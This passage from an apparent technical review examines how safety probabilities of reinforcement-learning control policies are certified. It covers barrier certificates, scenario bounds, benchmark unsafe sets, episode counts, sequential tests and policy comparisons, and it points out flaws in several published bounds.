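For example, the evenly spaced barrier from the previous section has c = 0.033 and a bound of 0.33 over 10 steps. But the barrier falls by 0.2 from states 1 and 2, so the printed formula would give c = −0.2. Since c may not be negative, it would become 0, and the failure bound would also be 0.

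The formula could be a misprint of a correct program. But taking the maximum over states and actions would give a bound that holds for every policy, including one that makes the robot fall, so it could not certify high safety for a robot that can fall. For a given policy, the program should use that policy's action in each state and then take the maximum over states.

The published numbers allow a separate test that needs only the condition at the start state, where B equals η. Even for the most favourable action, the condition is

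estimated average of B − η + ε · ‖B‖ ≤ c.

The estimated average should not be negative, because B is not supposed to be. With this kernel, the norm of a function is never smaller than its value at any state, so ‖B‖ is at least ν. It follows that

c / ν ≥ ε − η / ν.

For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Majumdar and colleagues used 2,000 samples, which makes ε about 0.093 by their calculation. They report a safety probability of at least 0.958, or a failure bound of 0.042. Since the failure bound is η/ν + (c/ν) · T, η/ν can be no more than 0.042, and so c/ν is at least 0.051. Over the Hopper's 1,000 steps, the growth term (c/ν) · T alone is at least 51. The reported parameters therefore imply a failure bound far above 1, which provides no safety guarantee.

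More generally, no choice of η can bring the bound below ε. The bound is lowest when η/ν equals ε and c is zero. Like the Hopper's, the reported failure bounds for a pole on a cart (0.028) and a two-legged walker (0.085) are below the ε of 0.093. The test does not contradict the results for the other four tasks, although the missing policy and the minimum over states affect those too. The value 0.093 also assumes a base-10 logarithm. With the natural logarithm, which is what "log" usually means in such theorems, ε is 0.130, and the humanoid's bound of 0.128 is also too low.

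A failure bound of 0.042 would require at least 9,800 samples by the published rate. This minimum assumes the most favourable barrier, with η/ν at 0.042 and no growth. If B were zero at the start, the whole bound would have to come from growth, which would require about 10 billion samples.

The test would not apply if the estimated average at the start state were clearly negative, which is possible because the weights can be negative. The program may also have used a smaller margin than the theorem requires, because the appendix calculates ‖B‖ from a second, regularized fit to the values of B, and regularization can make the norm too small. Either possibility could explain the reported figures, but they still wouldn't be valid bounds. The policies may still be very safe, but the evidence for that has to come from running them.

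### A kernel barrier for a fixed policy

LUCID, a tool by Casablanca and colleagues, avoids several of these problems. It evaluates one fixed policy, so it estimates growth under the actions that policy takes. It also includes the growth condition in the search for B instead of fitting B to labels first. Sadegh Soudjani is an author of both papers.

LUCID writes B as a sum of sine and cosine waves up to a fixed frequency. Such a function cannot change much between closely spaced points, so LUCID can check the conditions on a finite lattice and tighten them slightly to cover the states in between. The estimated average is linear in the amplitudes of the waves, so the search for B becomes a linear program that minimizes η + cT. *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers* (Schön, Zhong and Soudjani, 2026) presents the same type of barrier and tests it on two systems, one with a neural network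 controller.

The bounds from LUCID are much more modest than those from KBSE:

| System | State variables | Steps | Certified safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with noise | 1 | 15 | 93.07% |
| First nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 63.17% |
| Second nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 51.63% |
| Car overtaking, neural controller | 3 | 5 | 53.66% |

Simulations from selected start states put the actual safety probability at about 95 to 100 percent. The linear system shows how loose even the best of these bounds is. At each step its state halves and then moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The state starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must stay between −0.9 and 0.9. A failure on the first step would take a disturbance of at least 6.5 standard deviations. The chance of any failure in 15 steps is below one in a billion, while the certified upper limit on that chance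 is 7 percent.

The figures for the two nonlinear systems also leave out the margin for estimation error. Casablanca and colleagues state that they certify safety for these systems only under the distribution estimated from 1,000 samples. Including the margin would lower the bounds further. The computation for the overtaking car took 94 minutes for three state variables and five steps, with 70 lattice points per variable. A lattice that fine would have about 2 × 10²⁰ points for the Hopper's 11 variables.

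### Drawing the guarantee from whole trajectories

Scenario optimization gets a guarantee from complete runs. A designer wants to choose some parameters so that a constraint holds in nearly all random cases, or scenarios. The designer samples N scenarios, discards k that violate the constraint, and finds the best parameters for the rest. A theorem by the control theorists Marco Campi and Simone Garatti limits how often the solution will violate the constraint in new cases. With m parameters, that probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

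C(k+m−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k+m−1.

With one parameter, the first factor is 1 and the sum stops at k. This is the condition behind the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the theorem gives the same limit as counting failures. With more parameters, a solution can more easily fit the sample by chance, so the limit rises. For 1,000 scenarios with no violations and β = 0.001, ε is 0.0069 with one parameter and 0.0147 with five.

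In *PAS*, Singh and Easwaran (2024) applied the theorem to trained policies. Their method needs only a simulator that reports a cost at every step. A trajectory violates the constraint if its total discounted cost exceeds a threshold. The method uses only the trajectories that don't violate the constraint to fit a linear function of the state, B(s) = w · s + b. The states where B is at least zero form the "barrier region". This region has to contain the start states, and a trajectory inside it should stay inside.

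These conditions do not involve the unsafe set, so a region that covers the entire state space satisfies them. In two of the three test tasks, the region for a poorly trained policy covered the full range of positions, including the unsafe ones. In a navigation task, the region for a poorly trained policy contained 54,641 recorded unsafe states, and the region for a better policy contained 2,431. These regions do not separate the start from the unsafe set, as a barrier in the earlier sense must.

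The safety probability does not depend on the region in any case. Singh and Easwaran calculate it from

ε = ( k + L + √( L² + 2kL ) ) / N, where L = ln(1/β).

This formula uses only the number of trajectories, the number of violations and the confidence level. It is a simplified, somewhat looser version of the one-parameter limit. For 1,000 trajectories without a violation and β = 0.001, it gives 0.0138, twice the exact value. The result is valid because whether a whole trajectory violates the cost limit does not depend on the barrier's parameters. But because the formula relies only on a count of failures, an evaluator could get a tighter bound from the same trajectories without fitting a barrier.

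With 10,000 trajectories and a confidence of 99.999 percent, the method gave these lower bounds:

| Task | Poorly trained policy | Better trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.333 | 0.997 |
| Mountain car | 0.303 | 0.824 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.141 | 0.984 |

The method clearly separates the policies, but the shares of trajectories that passed are not safety probabilities in the sense used so far. The cost threshold was 20, and each unsafe step added 10 in the navigation task and 5 in the pole task. A trajectory could therefore spend two steps in the unsafe set in the navigation task, or four in the pole task, and still count as safe. The true safety probabilities are at most the reported shares.

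The formula also requires k to be the full number of violations. When Singh and Easwaran discarded only 100 of the several thousand violating trajectories of the poorly trained navigation policy, they got a high safety probability, which they note is wrong. The formula likewise gives 0.984 for k = 100.

### Two barriers and a second round of training

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) extends the method to give both lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, and also uses it to choose what the policy trains on. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image of the system into a short list of numbers, learns from the states that occur in training. The method then fits two linear barriers to the compressed states, one around a cautious estimate of the safe region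 and the other around a more generous estimate.

States between the two barriers are "tentatively unsafe". In the second phase of training, the program finds start states that led to such states or similar-looking ones, and trains the policy further from those start states. This is a plausible way to focus training on the policy's weak points, and it does not require the barriers to be valid certificates.

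To calculate the bounds, Prashant and Easwaran restate the scenario theorem as a simple formula:

ε ≥ ( k + m − 1 + √( 2k ln(1/δ) + 2(m − 1) ln(1/δ) ) ) / N,

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong result. With one parameter and no violations, every term is zero and so is ε. One successful run would thus prove that a policy never fails, at any confidence level. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the theorem itself requires 0.0069. The 2024 formula had two further terms in ln(1/δ) that prevented this.

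The error is largest for policies that rarely violate the constraints. With one violation in 1,000 runs, the formula gives 0.0047 and the theorem 0.0092. With 100 violations, the formula gives 0.137, slightly above the required 0.133. The one-parameter case is the relevant comparison because here too, whether a trajectory is labeled safe or unsafe does not depend on the barriers. With more parameters, the formula no longer gives exactly zero, but it can still be too low. For five parameters and no violations, it gives 0.0114, but the theorem requires 0.0147.

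The tests used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Each policy first trained with plain PPO and then continued with one of several methods. Prashant and Easwaran report these lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, based on 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.001:

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
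| Second phase with the two barriers | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Second phase with plain PPO | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Second phase with curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

The upper bounds fell most with the new method. Prashant and Easwaran describe this as a tighter guarantee, but the second phase also produced a different policy, and the average reward on the Ant task rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower bound for CartPole fell from 0.21 to 0.10, and the new upper bound of 0.15 is below the old lower bound. If the bounds are right, the policy became safer, which explains part of the drop in the upper bounds.

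Counting the unsafe trajectories provides a useful check on these ranges. For 1,000 runs with an error rate of 0.001 on each side, an exact binomial interval is at most about 0.10 wide. The ranges after the first phase are 0.30 and 0.27 wide, so a count would have estimated the failure probability much more precisely. The final CartPole range is too narrow, at 0.05, while an exact interval around that failure rate would be about 0.065 wide.

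The table also averages the bounds over several training runs, each with its own policy, so the reported values are not bounds for any one of those policies. Even if an upper bound of 0.15 did hold for a policy, that policy could still fail about one time in seven.

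## Unsafe regions and results in benchmark control tasks

Standard control tasks usually come with a reward but no unsafe set, so researchers who want to test safety add one. Most of them take an existing simulator and forbid some range of one or two state variables. Majumdar and colleagues did this for the seven tasks on which they tested KBSE, the kernel method from the previous section:

| Task | State variables | Unsafe set | Certified safety probability |
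|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | Rod angle of −0.8 or lower | 0.643 |
| Mountain car | 2 | Car at position −1.0 or further left | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | Cart 0.3 or more from the centre | 0.972 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | Height of 0.8 m or less, or angle of 0.2 radians or more | 0.958 |
| Walker (two legs) | 17 | Height of 0.9 m or less, or angle of 1 radian or more | 0.915 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | Height of 0.25 m or less | 0.729 |
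| Humanoid | 376 | Height of 1.05 m or less | 0.872 |

The last column lists the published figures, although the flaws in their derivation affect all seven tasks.

### What the limits mean physically

In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. It cannot drive straight up, so it first backs up the left slope to gain speed. The track ends at −1.2, but the limit at −1.0 restricts the run-up. Under the task's standard equations of motion, a car that starts at −0.5 and reverses at full power reaches about −1.04, slightly past the limit. However, a car that stops at −0.7 and then drives right at full power still reaches the top, so a policy can solve the task without violating the limit.

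Holding the standard pendulum's rod still at an angle θ from upright takes 5 sin θ newton-metres of torque, and the motor supplies at most 2, which is enough only up to 0.41 radians. If the task keeps this motor, a rod at rest at −0.6 radians is inside the safe set but certain to fall past the limit at −0.8. Tightening the limit to −0.5 would not change the resting positions from which the rod can be kept safe, and would only exclude some rods that start further down and are already swinging upward.

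In the inverted pendulum task, the constraint limits the cart's position on the track. The cart catches a leaning pole by driving underneath it, so a shorter permitted track leaves less room for large corrections. Dropping the pole ends the episode but does not violate the constraint.

The limits for the walking robots rule out crouching and falling. They also restrict some fast gaits, since the Ant can run faster with its legs bent and its body close to the ground. Majumdar and colleagues call the angle in the Hopper and Walker tasks a "pedal angle", but its limits match the simulator's default limits on torso tilt. They also give two height limits for the Humanoid, 1.05 metres in the results and 1.1 in the task description.

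### Regions to steer around

The four tasks of Wang and colleagues, whose soft barriers also appeared in the previous section, mostly forbid a small region between the start and the goal:

| Task | State variables | Unsafe set | Safe runs | Reported lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 2 | s₁ from −1 to 0 with s₂ from 1.2 to 1.7 | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Cart at −0.75 or further left | 100% | 86.6% |
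| Rocket landing | 13 | Cylinder of radius 1 | 100% | 89.9% |
| Drone flight | 13 | Cylinder of radius 1 | 100% | 93.2% |

The position of the unsafe region determines how much it interferes with the task. The drone starts near (−8, −6, 9) and has to reach the origin, and a straight flight would clip the top of the forbidden cylinder. The rocket would miss its cylinder by about 2 units on a straight path, so the constraint matters only because rockets do not descend in straight lines. The pole starts at an angle of about 30 degrees, and the cart has 0.6 to 0.8 units of track on one side to recover it.

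Some of these unsafe sets don't quite match the danger they represent. In the two-dimensional system, s₂ sets the speed at which s₁ changes, so the forbidden rectangle resembles a speed limit near the target. But the rectangle has an upper edge, so a system that passes through at s₂ = 2 counts as safe. The rocket's unsafe set likewise includes only states below certain speeds, so a rocket that flew through the cylinder fast enough would not violate the constraint.

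### Lowering the Hopper's limit

Majumdar and colleagues trained the Hopper with three different height limits, leaving the angle limit unchanged:

| Height limit | Violations during training | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | 3,745 | 5.7 hours |
| 0.75 m | 2,155 | 5.0 hours |
| 0.70 m | 0 | 3.9 hours |

They present this as evidence that relaxing the specification reduces training time, because the program has fewer violations to correct. For a fixed policy, a lower limit can only raise the safety probability, since every run that stays above 0.8 metres also stays above 0.7. But the drop to zero violations probably has a different cause.

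According to Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the simulator by default ends an episode when the torso is no higher than 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians or more. At a limit of 0.70, the unsafe set therefore consists of the states that end the episode. At each step, the KBSE program checks whether the current state is unsafe before it carries out the chosen action. If the simulator resets the robot after a fall, the program never checks the fallen state, so it would record no violations even if the robot fell in every episode. Majumdar and colleagues do not mention this explanation, but some of their test episodes ended early, so the default rule was probably in force.

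The drop from 3,745 to 2,155 is also weak evidence. For the original limit of 0.80, the paper's main results give 5,250 violations instead of 3,745, and a training time of 3.3 hours instead of 5.7. Two runs with the same limit differed by 1,505 violations, almost as much as the difference of 1,590 between the first two rows of the table.

The other walking robots have similar rules. An episode ends at a height of 0.8 metres in Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* and 1.0 metre in Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*. For the Ant, the height is 0.2 metres, according to MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, which reimplements the standard task. The recorded violations of the height limits therefore occur in a band only 5 to 10 centimetres high, just above the height at which the simulator treats the robot as fallen.

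### Violations during training

The Ant spent 17.5 percent of its training steps in the unsafe set (105,113 of 600,000). The rate was 8.4 percent for the pendulum and 0.9 percent for the Hopper, while the inverted pendulum had 24 violations in 200,000 steps.

Majumdar and colleagues say that violations become much rarer late in training. To show this, they report how much of the training had passed when 90 percent of the violations had occurred. If the violation rate were constant, this figure would be 90 percent. It was 7 percent for the inverted pendulum and 21 percent for the Humanoid, where violations were rare after the early stages, but 82 percent for the pendulum task. The last 18 percent of the pendulum's training still contained a tenth of its violations, so the rate had fallen only to about half its average.

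The paper gives no such counts for the Lagrangian algorithms, on the grounds that their problem formulation does not permit violations in a quantitative sense. But a program can count visits to the unsafe set under any algorithm. Without those counts, there is no evidence that KBSE made exploration safer than the alternatives did.

### A perfect record and a bound of 86.6 percent

Wang and colleagues ran each trained policy 500 times from random start states and repeated the training five times. On the cart task, every run was safe. This is consistent with their reported lower bound of 86.6 percent, since the true safety probability can be higher than the bound.

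The simulations provide much stronger evidence here, since 500 runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the failure probability at 95 percent confidence. This bound applies to each of the five policies separately. For the bounds to hold for all five at once with the same confidence, the 5 percent chance of error must be divided among them, which raises each bound to 0.9 percent.

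The limit covers only the start states in the test, which were very similar. The cart always started with the same velocity and the pole with the same angular velocity, while the pole's angle varied by only 0.1 radians. The result provides little information about a cart that starts at a different speed.

Two algorithms that limit expected cost served as baselines. On the cart task, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 89.3 percent of runs and FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimization in policy space) in 84.2 percent. Comparing PPO-Lagrangian's 89.3 percent with the soft barrier's 86.6 percent would rank them in the wrong order, because the first is a measured frequency and the second is a cautious bound. The soft barrier's measured frequency was clearly higher than the baselines' on the cart task, but not on every task. FOCOPS was also safe in every rocket run, and PPO-Lagrangian in every drone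 run.

### Five test episodes

KBSE's test results take the form of average costs, which appear to count the unsafe steps in an episode. SAC-Lagrangian was the strongest of the four baselines on several tasks:

| Task | KBSE: cost | KBSE: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: cost | SAC-Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.8 | −165 | 4.2 | −120 |
| Mountain car | 18.2 | 93.0 | 12.0 | 93.4 |
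| Inverted pendulum | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 0 | 3,204 | 0 | 2,992 |
| Walker | 0 | 3,820 | 9.0 | 1,735 |
| Ant | 0 | 5,820 | 411.8 | −283 |
| Humanoid | 0 | 5,483 | 0 | 5,470 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that KBSE generally achieves higher reward at lower cost. The Walker and Ant results support this, with KBSE beating all four baselines by a wide margin. On the pendulum and the mountain car, however, SAC-Lagrangian had a lower cost and a higher reward than KBSE. The Humanoid results are practically the same. Staying up for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points by itself, so the two policies differ by 14 points in the roughly 480 that they earned by walking.

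The reliability of these averages depends on the number of test episodes, which the paper does not state. It appears to have been five, because every average cost and every average episode length is a multiple of 0.2, as the average of five whole numbers must be. With ten episodes, about half of the averages should have an odd digit after the decimal point. Leaving out costs of zero and full-length episodes, there are 36 averages, and the chance that all 36 would have an even digit there with ten episodes is about 1 in 70 billion.

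Five episodes without a failure exclude only failure probabilities above 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The Humanoid's certified figure allows a failure probability of 12.8 percent, and a policy that failed that often would still complete five episodes without a failure half the time. Confirming the Hopper's figure of 0.958 by counting failures would take 70 episodes with none. The zeros in the table therefore neither support nor contradict the certified probabilities.

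In the mountain car task, even a bad result over five episodes is not enough to reject the certificate. The average cost of 18.2 means 91 unsafe steps across the five episodes. Under the standard equations, a car that always drives at full power in its direction of travel spends at most about 30 steps beyond the line on one trip, so at least three of the episodes probably contained a violation. The certified safety probability of 0.572 allows failures in up to 43 percent of episodes, and a policy at that limit would fail in three or more out of five with probability 37 percent.

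### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

Both DDPG-based baselines had a cost of zero on the mountain car, the best result of the five algorithms. Their rewards were −0.06 and −0.01, and all their episodes lasted the full 1,000 steps. The task gives 100 points for reaching the top and deducts a little for using the engine, so these policies hardly used the engine and never reached the top. A car that stays in the valley is perfectly safe, so it would be correct for a test of safety probability to classify these policies as safe.

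A policy that has zero cost but hardly moves can be harder to spot when the robot earns points for staying upright. On the Hopper task, SAC with the PID version of the multiplier had a cost of zero and a reward of 1,035. The Hopper receives 1 point per step for not falling, which accounts for 1,000 of those points. Its reward for moving forward is its speed in metres per second, and each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the remaining 35 points correspond to about 0.3 metres of progress in 8 seconds. The KBSE policy also had a cost of zero but covered nearly 18 metres in the same time, which is a much harder problem.

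### How a fall can lower the cost

Ending an episode early also stops the count of unsafe steps, so the average cost can be low even when the controller often fails. With the PID version of DDPG, the Hopper had an average cost of 0.8, or 4 unsafe steps in five episodes. The episodes averaged 613.4 steps, or 3,067 in total. If only one had ended early, the other four alone would have totaled 4,000 steps. At least two therefore ended early, almost certainly because the robot fell or tilted too far. Either one violates the constraint, so the failure rate in the test was at least 40 percent.

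Early endings can also change the order of the algorithms, as they did for the Ant:

| Baseline | Average cost | Average length | Share of steps that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG-PID | 50.0 | 748.4 | 7% |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 164.0 | 252.4 | 65% |
| SAC-PID | 315.8 | 1,000 | 32% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 411.8 | 867.0 | 47% |

DDPG-Lagrangian has the second-lowest cost despite having the highest share of unsafe steps, because its episodes were so short. Neither column gives a safety probability. An evaluator who instead counts failed episodes has to include falls, even when the simulator resets the robot immediately.

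### Tasks that end at the first violation

Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), avoided this problem by ending every episode at the first violation and counting the unsafe episodes. The share of unsafe episodes is then a direct estimate of the failure probability, provided that the policy stays fixed. Their four tasks use a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and in three of them the reward draws the policy toward the unsafe set:

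| Task | Rewarded behavior | Unsafe set | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Keeping the rod upright | Rod more than 1.5 radians from upright | 200 |
| Tilt | Holding the rod at 0.41 radians | Rod more than 1.5 radians from upright | 200 |
| Move | Moving the cart far from the centre | Pole beyond 0.2 radians or cart beyond 0.9 | 1,000 |
| Swing | Tilting the pole as far as possible | Pole beyond 1.5 radians or cart beyond 0.9 | 1,000 |

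In the Tilt task, 0.41 radians is the steepest angle at which the motor can hold the rod, so the rod falls if it tilts slightly further. Move and Swing use the same cart and pole. Move limits the pole's angle to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), so its policy must accelerate gently, while a Swing policy may let the pole drop almost to horizontal as long as it can recover.

Luo and Ma wanted no violations, even during training. Their algorithm, CRABS (co-trained barrier certificate for safe reinforcement learning), starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward. It learns several models of the system's motion and a function h that is positive at the start state and negative on the unsafe set. It then searches for states with h ≥ 0 from which at least one model predicts the policy would reach a state with h < 0, and adjusts h and the policy to eliminate them. If none remain and the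 models are accurate enough, the policy can never leave the region where h ≥ 0.

To explore, CRABS samples several slightly random actions and takes one whose predicted next states all stay in that region. If no sampled action qualifies, it uses the safe policy's action. The new data improve the models, which usually lets the region grow, and the cycle repeats.

CRABS had no violations in four training runs on each task. The other algorithms typically had hundreds, and even on the simple pendulum they needed at least 80 unsafe episodes. One of them, the safety-critic method of Srinivasan and colleagues, learns what is dangerous from examples of failure, so it cannot avoid failures altogether. It also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, and Luo and Ma did not count the unsafe steps in that data. Plain SAC earned the highest reward on Move and Swing, so CRABS traded some performance for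 safety.

The count of zero violations covers a series of changing policies, so it does not bound the failure probability of the final one. The proof doesn't cover this result either, because it requires that the models' predictions always include the true next state. Luo and Ma approximate this condition with an ensemble of neural networks and call the approximation heuristic. They tested only systems with two to four state variables because models of larger systems need far more data.

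*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) used somewhat larger systems, up to a drone with 12 state variables, and also ended episodes at the first violation. Its filter plans several steps ahead with an ensemble of learned models. The filter changes an action if any model predicts that the system could not stay within its limits and return to a known safe region. It learned from 8,000 recorded steps of a cautious controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps per second.

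The filter led to far fewer violations than the other algorithms, but did not eliminate them. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20 percent, cut violations by about another factor of ten, to zero for a pendulum and nearly zero for the drone. A pole on a cart was harder, even though it has only four state variables, because it starts in an unstable position. Slightly expanding the explored region can lead to states from which the controller has not yet learned to recover.

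### Suites that add up the cost

The widely used suites Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium instead add up a cost over each episode. Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019 with robots that navigate among hazards, and Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023 with more tasks. In its velocity tasks, walking robots earn more reward for moving faster but incur a cost at every time step they exceed a speed limit.

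Raising the speed limit makes these tasks easier, just as lowering the height limit does for the Hopper. A fall violates the Hopper's height limit, but a robot that topples over at low speed stays within the speed limit, although it earns little reward. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, an Ant episode ends when the robot falls headfirst.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a safety filter on the velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot). The filter first learns a model of the robot's motion from a million recorded transitions. During training, it corrects each action so that a control barrier function stays above its limit, with a margin for the model's uncertainty. If no action meets this condition, the filter allows a violation at a high penalty, so the robot can still exceed the speed limit.

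Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE with FOCOPS and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and tightened the cost limits of all three to zero. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three robots, averaged over five training runs with 10 test episodes after each update. The Lagrangian version of TRPO earned more reward on the Hopper and the Walker, but had far more violations. The comparison is somewhat uneven because CAPSULE used a million recorded transitions in addition to the million training steps that every method took.

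The violation counts are not comparable between robots. A Walker that moves dangerously often falls, which ends the episode and the count. A HalfCheetah episode continues even if the robot topples, and all the algorithms had many more violations on HalfCheetah. The safety probability also can't be calculated from the published plots, since 100 violations in 10 episodes could all come from one episode or be spread across all ten.

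## Telling a safe policy from an unsafe one

A failure probability of 3 percent may be acceptable for a toy and far too high for a car, so an estimate gives no verdict until someone sets a limit. The evaluator has to fix two numbers before the test: the highest acceptable failure probability and the confidence level. Anyone who picks them afterwards can choose values that suit the result. A policy is then

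- safe if the upper bound on its failure probability is at or below the limit,
- unsafe if the lower bound is above the limit,
- undecided if the limit lies between the two bounds.

With a limit of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence for each bound, the number of failures leads to these verdicts:

| Runs | Safe | Undecided | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | never | 0 to 3 failures | 4 or more |
| 59 | 0 failures | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
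| 200 | 0 to 4 failures | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

Twenty runs cannot show that a policy is safe, because even with no failures the upper bound on the failure probability is 13.9 percent. Fifty-nine runs with no failures are just enough. The total chance of a wrong verdict is still at most 5 percent, since only one of the two verdicts can be wrong for any given policy.

The four-state system failed in 6 of 200 runs, which leaves it undecided, although its true failure probability of 3.2 percent is within the limit. About 450 runs would give it an even chance of a "safe" verdict, and a 90 percent chance would take more than 1,100. For the same limit at 90 percent confidence, GS and colleagues calculate that a "safe" verdict requires 45 runs if none fail, 306 if ten fail, and 2,275 if 100 fail. Policies close to the limit therefore take many runs to judge. Someone who has to decide about deployment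 anyway may refuse an undecided policy, but has no grounds for calling it unsafe.

### What it takes to call a policy unsafe

A barrier bound below the limit shows that a policy is safe, but a bound above it doesn't settle whether the policy is safe, because the barrier may be a poor one. The evenly spaced barrier for the four-state system gave a bound of 33 percent, and an evaluator who took that as evidence of danger would have rejected a policy that meets the 5 percent limit.

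Observed failures can justify an "unsafe" verdict, as in the table above. With a known model, so can a different kind of function. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, study conditions that give an upper bound on the safety probability, and so a lower bound on the failure probability. The simplest case uses a function v that rises by at least β per step on average while the system is safe, but can never exceed some maximum M. Such a system cannot stay safe for long, because v would run out of room. The probability that it is still safe after N steps is at most

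(M − v(start)) / ( β (N + 1) ).

For the four-state system, let v be minus the average number of steps until failure, which gives −240, −230, −185 and 0 for the four states. On average, v rises by exactly 1 per step, and it never exceeds 0. The chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is therefore at most 240/1,001, or 24 percent, so the system fails with probability at least 76 percent. The true failure probability is 98.5 percent. We can therefore conclude, without running the policy, that it is unsafe over 1,000 steps under any limit on failure probability below 76 percent. Over ten steps, v gives a bound on the chance of staying safe that is far above 1, so it doesn't settle whether the policy is safe.

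Requiring a fixed maximum causes problems in practice, since a polynomial on an unbounded state space has none. Xue and colleagues remove this requirement with new conditions, which they obtain by reversing the inequalities in a step-by-step recursion.

### Stopping early

A test can accept an unsafe policy or fail to accept a safe one, and the confidence level limits only the first error. Suppose a policy may fail in at most 5 percent of runs, and the test requires 59 runs with no failures. A policy that fails in 1 percent of runs is well within the limit, yet it has a 45 percent chance of failing the test.

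More runs reduce the chance of rejecting a safe policy, but adding runs until a policy passes increases the chance of accepting an unsafe one. Suppose an evaluator accepts a policy after 59 runs with no failures, after 93 with at most one, after 124 with at most two, or after 153 with at most three. Each rule on its own has an error rate below 5 percent, but a policy that fails in just over 5 percent of runs has about a 10.6 percent chance of passing at one of the four points. A fixed-sample bound limits the error rate of a single test, and this evaluator tests up to four times. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe adding trials to a finished fixed-sample test as a form of p-hacking.

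A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) do in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Applied to a 5 percent limit on failures, the method starts with a capital of 1 and bets on safe runs. After each run the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ (0.05 − Y),

where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run, and λ is the stake, which the evaluator sets before seeing the outcome. If the true failure probability is 5 percent or more, the capital cannot grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by the same reasoning that gives the barrier bound for an unlimited run. The evaluator can therefore look after every run and accept the policy as soon as the capital reaches 20.

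At the highest permitted stake, a safe run multiplies the capital by 1/0.95 and a failure reduces it to zero. The capital passes 20 after 59 safe runs, so this bet is equivalent to the usual failure-free test. At half that stake, a failure only halves the capital. The capital then passes 20 after 116 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 27 more. With the best constant stake, the four-state system would need roughly 800 runs on average to pass, but choosing that stake requires knowing the failure probability in advance. Practical methods adjust the stake as results come in. A second capital, staked on failures, can lead to an "unsafe" verdict in the same way.

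How efficient a sequential test is depends on the bound behind it. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops sampling a language model's answers once an interval around the violation rate lies entirely on one side of the limit. The interval extends to either side of the observed rate by

√( ln( 2 log₂(2n) / δ ) / (2n) ).

For a 5 percent limit and δ = 0.05, this would take about 1,220 answers with no violations. The formula gives the same width whether violations are rare or common, although rates near zero vary much less from sample to sample.

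Snyder and colleagues designed their test for comparing two robot policies on success or failure. The evaluator fixes the accepted chance of a false claim and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses the test to decide whether the new policy is better, the old one is better, or testing should continue. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the evaluator makes no claim. The method needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential evaluation needed 25 to 35 percent fewer simulated runs than fixed batches, a reduction of about 500 to 700 runs.

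### Comparing two policies

Suppose policy A has no failures in 50 runs and policy B has three. A looks safer, and a table of results would rank it first. To apply Fisher's exact test, we take the total of three failures in 100 runs as given and suppose that the policies are equally safe. The chance that all three failures fall to the same policy is then

2 · C(50, 3) / C(100, 3) = 0.24.

If the two policies were equally safe, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, so the test does not show that one is safer than the other. With no failures for A, B would need to fail six times in 50 runs to bring that probability below 0.05. The runs also don't establish whether either policy meets the 5 percent limit.

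Two policies can get different verdicts without good evidence that they differ. If each is run 59 times, a policy with no failures is judged safe, while the verdict on a policy with one failure is undecided. But a single failure across both sets of runs has to occur in one set or the other, even if the policies are equally safe. Claiming that one policy is safer than the other requires a separate test that compares them directly.

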